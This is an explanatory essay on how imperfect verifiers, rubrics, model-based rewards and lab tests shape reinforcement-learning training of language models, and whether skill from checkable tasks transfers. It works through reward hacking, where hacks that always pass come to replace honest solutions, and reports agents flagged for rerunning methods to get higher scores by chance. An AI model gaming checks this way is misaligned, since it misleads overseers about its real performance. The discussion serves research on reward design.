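Since nearly every checker for code makes mistakes, it matters whether the mistakes slow training down or turn it in the wrong direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO. Let δ_FP be the share of wrong answers that pass and δ_FN the share of correct answers that fail. The result depends on

$$J = 1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}$$

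A correct answer passes with probability 1 − δ_FN and a wrong one with probability δ_FP, and *J* is the first probability minus the second. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, training makes correct answers more common. If *J* is zero, training has no systematic effect on how common they are, and if *J* is negative, training makes them less common.

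Suppose that a model gets a problem right a quarter of the time, and the checker passes 30 per cent of wrong answers and fails 20 per cent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 250 are correct and 200 of those pass. Of the 750 wrong answers, 225 pass. More than half of the passes are therefore wrong. But *J* is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, so training still works. The average reward is 0.425 and σ is about 0.494, which gives correct answers an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.425)/0.494 ≈ +0.76 and wrong ones (0.3 − 0.425)/0.494 ≈ −0.25. For the same model, other error rates give:

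| Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | *J* | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.5 | +0.76 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

METR found that about half of the passing changes were unacceptable, but this doesn't mean that training on such tests would fail. *J* depends on the share of bad answers that pass, which METR's figure doesn't measure.

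Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and adding errors to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that as long as *J* stays above zero, errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final result. Speed still matters in practice because developers have to stop training at some point.

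A bigger limitation is that the simple calculation treats all wrong answers alike, even though reward hacks pass much more reliably than ordinary mistakes. Suppose 25 per cent of a model's answers are honest and correct, 1 per cent are hacks that always pass, and 74 per cent are ordinary wrong answers that always fail. The tests are slightly too narrow, so they reject 5 per cent of correct answers. Only 1 in 75 wrong answers passes, so *J* is 1 − 1/75 − 0.05, or about 0.94, and training starts well. But training gradually removes the ordinary wrong answers. Once only hacks are left among the wrong answers, every wrong answer passes, and *J* is 1 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.05. From then on, training slowly replaces honest solutions with hacks.

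Rad and colleagues allow for this in principle, noting that the error rates can change as the model learns. But a developer who measures a checker's errors only once, before training starts, would miss it. The example also shows how the two faults in code tests can combine. When tests sometimes reject correct solutions, a hack that always passes has an advantage over honest work.

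## What replaces the verifier where correctness cannot be formalised?

Even a faulty unit test checks something definite, but nobody can write a test for legal advice or a research plan that everyone would accept as defining "correct". Skill gained in mathematics and code may carry over to such tasks, but developers also want to train models on them directly, so they have built rewards that need no formal specification. Each of these rewards needs another source for its standard of correctness.

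### Four obstacles

Subjects resist formalisation for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

- Nobody agrees on the specification. Most readers can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one, but they couldn't list the conditions that every clear explanation meets.
- The answer depends on facts that someone has to observe. To find out whether a new molecule sticks to a virus, a chemist usually has to make it and look.
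- Feedback is slow or expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million scored answers. If each score required a laboratory test costing $100, a run of the same length would cost $530 million.
- People disagree about values. Two councillors can agree on exactly what a clinic and a flood barrier would achieve, and still disagree about which to build.

### Reasonable notice

Suppose a contract between a flour supplier and a bakery lets either side end it "on reasonable notice". After 12 years, the supplier gives 30 days' notice, but the bakery needs about three months to find another supplier. Did the supplier keep to the contract?

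A programmer could write a checker in two lines:

```python
def reasonable(notice_days, years_of_trading):
    return notice_days >= 10 * years_of_trading
```

At 10 days per year, this rule requires 120 days after 12 years, so the supplier fails. The supplier's lawyer would change the 10 to a 2, which requires only 24 days, so the supplier passes. Both programs run without errors, and Lean could prove either verdict from the matching definition. But the two sides disagree about how many days per year to require, and choosing that number determines the verdict.

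A longer function wouldn't help. A court would probably consider how much the bakery depended on this supplier and what is usual in the trade. The function could include both, but someone would have to choose how to weigh them, and that choice would settle the dispute just as the 10 did.

The programmer could instead define reasonable notice as whatever a court would accept. This definition is faithful to the contract, but no computer can run it. The closest runnable substitute is a model that predicts the court's decision from past judgments, which are human text.

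The vagueness also has a purpose. The two firms could have written "30 days", and perhaps they didn't because they couldn't foresee how their businesses would change. Someone who formalises a theorem tries to recover the meaning its author had in mind, but the firms may not have had any number in mind.

Software can still check some parts of the case. It can confirm that 30 days' notice given on 3 March runs out on 2 April, and Lean can check that a lawyer's conclusion follows from her stated assumptions.

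### Rubrics scored by a model

A teacher who can't define a good essay can still mark one against a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, turns this into a reward for training. Each prompt *x* has its own list of *k* criteria. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer *y* meets each criterion, so *c* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight *w* for each criterion, the reward is

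$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

For a prompt that asks for advice to the bakery, a rubric and the judge's verdicts might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that the contract doesn't define reasonable notice | 4 | Yes |
| Takes the 12 years of trading into account | 3 | No |
| Advises the bakery to record what the change of supplier costs | 2 | Yes |
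| Uses no legal jargon | 1 | No |

The answer scores (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and GRPO can use this score just as it would a pass or fail. A final-answer check is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the stored one.

The rubric gives points for dealing with the right issues, so its author doesn't have to decide whether 30 days was enough. But the author still has to decide what good advice contains. If the best advice was to offer the supplier a higher price, an answer would earn no points for saying so. Silver and Sutton's objection to human scoring therefore applies here too.

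The standard depends on human text, because a person or a model trained on human text writes the criteria, and another such model interprets them. The judge may also credit an answer that mentions the 12 years without using them, which is an easy form of reward hacking. But some criteria don't need a model to judge them, such as whether a program runs, which a computer can check directly.

Rubrics can also improve training where a checker already exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a final-answer check would miss. Such a rubric could catch an answer that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The survey also reports an experiment that used a checker for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both worked better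 than using either alone.

### The model's own probability of a reference answer

Sometimes the correct answer has been written down, but a program can't recognise it when it is worded differently. If the stored answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", a simple checker rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model that is being trained as its own judge. The model writes *M* solutions to a question, usually 16, each followed by a final answer. To score an answer *a* against the reference answer *a*\*, the software computes

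$$R(a,a^*)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(a\mid s_j,x)\,P(a^*\mid s_j,x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(a\mid s_j,x)}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the written reasoning of solution *j*, without its final answer. The result is the average probability that the model writes the reference answer, with the most weight on those solutions that would also lead it to *a*. An answer therefore scores well if the same reasoning tends to produce both it and the reference.

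Suppose there are only two solutions. Solution 1 argues that quantum physics is random, and solution 2 argues that it is deterministic. The model's probabilities for the final answer might be:

| Answer | After solution 1 | After solution 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The second answer's score is (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.02)/(0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 0.58. This is as high as the reference's score, although the software had no rule stating that the two mean the same thing.

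The method can also reward mistakes. One question in Xiao and colleagues' training data asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. The answer 13 probably earned partial credit because the same reasoning leads to both 13 and 14, though Xiao and colleagues attribute its score to its closeness to 14. Someone who correctly lists the multiples (63, 133, 203 and so on up to 973) can easily miscount by one. Partial credit makes sense for such a slip, but an engineer who needs the exact number would prefer that the model received none.

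The formula also has a blind spot. If the model has the same 10 per cent chance of writing the reference answer after every solution, that 0.1 factors out of the sum, and every answer earns 0.1, whether right or wrong. The model then learns nothing, even from a correct answer. This is one reason to combine the method with ordinary rules, and Xiao and colleagues tested a simple average of the two. Their results for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over six benchmarks, were:

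| Reward | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Exact match with the reference | 49.5% | 44.7% |
| Handwritten matching rules | 51.7% | 51.1% |
| A separate verifier model | 51.8% | 50.3% |
| The model's own probabilities | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Average of rules and own probabilities | 52.5% | 51.4% |

The general questions came from university subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. The new reward clearly beats exact matching but only slightly beats handwritten rules. Four of the six benchmarks are competition mathematics and the other two are multiple choice, so none tests the free-form answers the method was designed for.

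This reward measures answers against a reference answer that somebody already had, and the model judges resemblance largely from what it learned from text. Like a final-answer check, the reward can't confirm a result that is new to everyone. It also wouldn't settle the bakery's dispute, because the reference answer would be one person's opinion about the 30 days.

### Critics for informal proofs

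*DeepSeekMath-V2* needs no reference answer. Its reward for proofs in ordinary language comes from criticism, and the training works in four steps:

1. A verifier model reads a proof, lists its faults and grades it.
2. A further check, called meta-verification, asks whether the listed faults are real.
3. The proof writer earns a reward for a good proof, and also for finding and fixing its own faults before it submits one.
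4. As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The developers then spend more computing on each proof and use the verdicts to train the verifier further, without human graders.

The second step is necessary because a critic can give the right grade for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof goes wrong at line 12, but the critic objects to line 4, which is fine. The low grade is still correct, so a reward based only on grades would encourage the critic to invent faults. A writer that followed its advice would then spoil line 4 and leave the error in line 12.

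The second and fourth steps depend on each other, as some rough numbers illustrate. If one reading finds a subtle error 30 per cent of the time, 16 independent readings will find it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 per cent. But if each reading of a correct proof has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, 16 readings will raise at least one 81 per cent of the time. Extra readings therefore help only if something filters out the false alarms.

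Repeated readings also help only if they don't all contain the same mistake. A critic trained on a thousand documents that wrongly call 8,051 prime might accept a proof relying on that claim in each of 16 readings, while Lean would reject it.

The standard in this case is partly independent of human text. People wrote the grading criteria, and the critic learned about proofs from text and graded examples. But logic determines whether one line of a proof follows from the line before it, so a good criticism can expose an error that the training text contains. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold level on Olympiad problems using critics of this kind, but its developers say that significant challenges remain before such systems can solve research problems.

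Mathematics suits this method unusually well because once a critic has pointed to a faulty step, another reader can usually confirm the fault. If a critic tells the flour supplier that 30 days was too short, nobody can confirm the claim in that way, and a second critic would only add another opinion.

### Experiments as checkers

Where the obstacle is a missing fact, laboratory tests can check the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. A protein that binds to another can block it or switch it on, as many drugs do.

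According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 started from the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to fit them. For one target, it first proposed how the designed protein might touch the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this contact. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, so the result isn't due to the language model alone. OpenAI tested 322 designs with the protein company Onava, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target.

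RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19 per cent success rate in its original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they don't give a precise ranking.

In a second round, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of proteins that already bound their targets. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 still bound (70 per cent). For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 new sequences still bound (66 per cent). Preserving a protein's binding is much easier than designing a new protein from its target's shape.

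No document could have recorded whether one of the model's new proteins would bind, since nobody had made that protein before. Of the substitutes for a formal verifier, an experiment depends least on human text, though people still choose the targets and decide how strong a signal counts as binding. A pass also shows only what the experiment measured, and a protein that binds in a test tube may be useless or harmful in a patient.

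The designs are probably new instances of a known kind by the standards in the opening section, because biologists already had a routine for designing proteins that bind, with tools such as RFdiffusion.

Onava's tests checked finished designs, and training a model on such tests would be much harder. When about 11 per cent of designs succeed, each pass or fail carries half a bit of information on average, so the 322 results together carry about 160 bits, or 20 bytes. The corresponding limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run was about 0.7 megabytes, some 35,000 times as much. A laboratory can get more information from each test by measuring how tightly a protein binds, but it still has to make the protein.

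Simulation is the obvious way to get faster feedback. On MotifBench, which uses a computer to check whether a designed protein has the required features, 43.7 per cent of designs by OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion and slightly fewer for GPT-6.2. 凤凰网 points out that these results still need experimental confirmation. A model trained against a simulation could learn to exploit the simulation's errors, and only an experiment would reveal this.

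### Research with and without a score

Two August 2026 studies, both from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, test models on different parts of AI safety research. They give some idea of how much a measurable result matters.

In the first study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and get a score.

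To calculate the score, the software first works out how much of the gap to perfection a method closes on each of several benchmarks:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If a model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 1.0. The final score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 50 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third scores 17 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 34 per cent, so agents gain little by raising scores on only some of the benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions.

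The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers, 28 in total, had proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

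The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested judgment instead, by asking models which of two proposals for safety research was better. Many such proposals concern questions that nobody can score, such as what risks future systems will pose, so the study used expert opinion as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings.

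Agreement between experts was 53 per cent before the discussions. Afterwards, it rose to 68 per cent among ratings they felt strongly about. Baig's team then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and estimated expert agreement of 77 per cent. On these clearer cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts only 60 per cent of the time.

The score of 60 per cent on 92 pairs may be no better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4 per cent of the time. The test included a dozen models, and the best of a dozen coin-tossers would do that well more than a third of the time. Fable 5's 69 per cent on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions is harder to explain by luck. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the benchmark, although both were among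 the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models in the second study had to choose between proposals without trying them. An agent in the first study that couldn't decide between two ideas could spend an hour testing both, so it hardly needed good judgment. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. The agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Who picks the starting point seems to matter little when a score is available within half an hour.

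People still have to specify what the score measures, though. For each behaviour, they had already decided what counted as an example and built benchmarks, some of which use a language model as the judge. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Abilities that the main score doesn't measure can also decline undetected. Instruction-following declined in all ten reported models, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Chen's team checked for lost abilities, but their test was too small to distinguish these declines from noise.

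TASTE has the opposite weakness, because it scores models on their agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the set-up in *TASTE* gave "either" (presumably the researchers and the models) enough resources for a considered opinion. If a model judges proposals better than the experts do, it will lose points wherever it disagrees with them. To find out who was right, someone would have to carry out both proposals and compare the results, and the experts would first have to agree on how to compare them.

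## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

A developer who can't build a good reward for legal advice might still hope that training a model on mathematics will improve its legal advice. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis revived an argument about how far the success of such training will spread. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the proof's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but doubted that it would lead to much elsewhere. He pointed out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people spent years building. A field like medicine has nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but didn't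 generalise to much else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew a very different conclusion from the proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Marcus is mostly talking about subjects without definite tests and Yudkowsky about subjects with them. Marcus's comparison with chess fits Lean better than Claude, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions about law.

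Success in mathematics could spread to other subjects in two ways. Developers could reuse the method by building a checker for another subject and training a model against it. Or the skill itself could carry over, so that a model trained only on mathematics also improves at medicine. Yudkowsky's claim depends only on developers reusing the method, but success would spread to a subject without a checker only if the skill carried over.

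### Progress that follows ease of checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei takes an intermediate position in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make training easier:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
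- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

The bakery's dispute over reasonable notice lacks the first property, and laboratory tests of proteins lack the second. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. He predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check.

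Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of unit tests. Mathlib is one such resource, and other fields could build similar ones.

His main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, and can't show that progress on those tasks has been slower.

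Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, makes a similar argument in his essay *Verifiability* (2025). He adds that progress on tasks that can't be verified has to come from imitation or from generalisation, "fingers crossed". Researchers can measure how much comes from generalisation by training a model on checkable problems and testing it on other tasks.

### Training on maths and testing on other subjects

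Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They then tested both copies on other subjects:

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning on maths | Imitation of maths solutions |
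|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
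| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning on maths raised scores on all eight other tests, while imitation lowered six of them. Scores as low as 1.7 per cent suggest that the model trained by imitation had often stopped answering in the format the tests required, so the drop in scores may overstate how much knowledge it lost.

The gains from reinforcement learning varied widely between tasks. The model gained 2.6 points in medicine, which is Marcus's example, and 0.8 points in following instructions. It gained most in planning, but imitation raised that score just as much, and the base model's planning score of 10.7 per cent may also reflect a problem with how it formatted its answers.

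The planning result has a large effect on the index Huan and colleagues use to summarise how much improvement carried over. The index divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in maths. For reinforcement learning, it is 79.6 per cent on the four tests of other reasoning. But the planning score rose by 511 per cent, while the science, programming and medicine scores rose by an average of 26 per cent. The maths scores rose by an average of 176 per cent, so without the planning test the index would be about 15 per cent.

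Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it disturbs the model less. It mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation less well, because the size of the shift in activity didn't predict the loss in performance. On the tests that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning shifted activity by 36.9 units and imitation by 38.2, but the model averaged 53.2 per cent after reinforcement learning and 21.1 per cent after imitation. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning, shifted by 113.7 units and averaged 29.0 per cent.

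In this experiment, some skill carried over from one checkable subject to another. Software can check the answers to every test used, so the results can't show what happens in a subject where nobody can write an answer key.

### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 checkable problems in six areas: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each area and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each set.

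Scores in maths, code and science rose even when the model was trained in a different area. Scores in the other three areas barely rose unless the model was trained in that area. Even in maths and code, training in other areas raised scores much more on easier tests than on hard ones such as the AIME. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining text included a great deal of maths, code and science, so later training in any subject could bring out what the models had already learned.

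Cheng and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 models can improve at maths even with random rewards. When coding scores rise after maths practice, then, little of the gain may come from skill carrying over from maths. A control run that gave random rewards for maths answers and then tested the model on code would show how much of the gain depends on correct rewards.

Zebra puzzles are a clearer case of a skill that didn't carry over from maths. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on maths scored 1.0 and 0.6 per cent, while Cheng and colleagues' model, which had practised such puzzles, scored 39.4 per cent. The larger maths-trained models did no better, at 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. Models could evidently learn this skill through training with checkers, but only when that training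 included the puzzles.

Getting better at hard maths can make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on the 2024 AIME (21.7 per cent against 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks (73.1 per cent against 82.3). The differences on harder coding and table questions were smaller and went in both directions.

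*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that the direction of transfer matters. It calculates guaranteed minimum scores for models trained on one of four subjects (maths, code, database queries or general reasoning) and tested on another. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the base model. Training on maths helped in the other three subjects, but training on those subjects did little for maths or slightly harmed it. Cheng and colleagues had found that maths benefits easily from training on other subjects, so the pattern seems to depend on the model and on how hard the test is.

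Training on checkable tasks may teach a way of working that carries over to other tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks, including two on which the model worked through software it had never trained with. A comparison of the model's work before and after training suggested that it had gained little new knowledge but had become better at finishing tasks. That could be useful in many jobs, though the benchmarks named in the study all test coding. The 20-point gain is also less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from only 20 long projects, of which the model completed one before training and five after.

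### Open-ended conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to the question of uncheckable tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a checker or from a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score whole answers. They tested each copy on maths, on code and on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

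| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
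| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on maths with a checker raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, 71 per cent of the gain from training on conversation. On AlpacaEval, the gain from maths was 45 per cent of the gain from conversation. So training on maths alone made the model much better at answering open-ended requests, which is the kind of transfer Karpathy hopes for.

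But the starting point was very low. A base model has had little or no practice at replying to people, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a complete answer at all. Imitating written maths solutions didn't have this effect; it left the Arena-Hard score at 25.5 per cent.

Training on more checkable problems didn't close the remaining gap. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable questions. It scored 65.0 per cent on Arena-Hard and 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained only on maths. Yin and colleagues conclude that a checker doesn't reward the qualities that matter in conversation.

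These two tests have no answer key, so another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged which of two answers was better. The judge may share some preferences with the reward model, which would favour the models trained with that reward model. The gap remains on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting, where the conversation-trained model scored 77.0 per cent and the maths-trained one 62.8 per cent.

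Skill also carried over from conversation to maths. The model trained on conversation almost matched the maths-trained model on MATH-500, although its training never supplied a correct answer. The model trained with the checker still did better on AIME problems, scoring 14.3 per cent compared with 11.7, but at this small scale a reward learned from human preferences was nearly as good for most maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise some correct reasoning.

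*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) shows how much a model can gain in law and writing from practising each subject directly. The project focuses on medicine, but it also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 multiple-choice law questions with stored answers and, separately, on 10,000 writing tasks scored by rubrics. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's scores on two law benchmarks from 41.8 to 60.8 and from 18.6 to 46.5. On a writing benchmark, the score rose from 33.7 to 67.4.

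The law result supports Yudkowsky's view that the method can spread, and it weakens the idea that only mathematics has suitable checkers. But it covers only legal questions with agreed answers, such as which statute applies, and leaves out those without one, such as whether 30 days' notice was reasonable. None of these studies tested whether training a model only on maths improves its legal advice, as judged by lawyers.

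### Faster progress at Anthropic

There is some evidence on Yudkowsky's example of a testable task, making better AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing budgets, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

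The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about tasks without clear answers, because METR measured progress mainly on tasks that have them. If Anthropic's next model improved twice as fast at programming but not at all at legal advice, a measure based on programming would still show that the pace of improvement had doubled. The estimate also doesn't show whether skill carried over from other tasks, because Anthropic may have trained its models directly on the kinds of tasks that METR counted.

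*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the parts of research that can't be scored, such as choosing what to study, either keep pace or don't slow down the rest. METR saw no clear bottleneck. But people can still supply the judgment while AI does the coding, so the acceleration so far doesn't show that models could take over both.

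METR tested some of that judgment two weeks later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the less checkable tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

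These results, and models' weak performance at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*, fit the jagged edge that Wei predicted. But they measure how good models are, not how much of their ability came from training on checkable tasks. A model could be far better than its predecessor at designing evaluations and still produce none that METR would use. To measure the carry-over, researchers would need to test the same model before and after that training, as Yin and colleagues did, but have experts judge the work.
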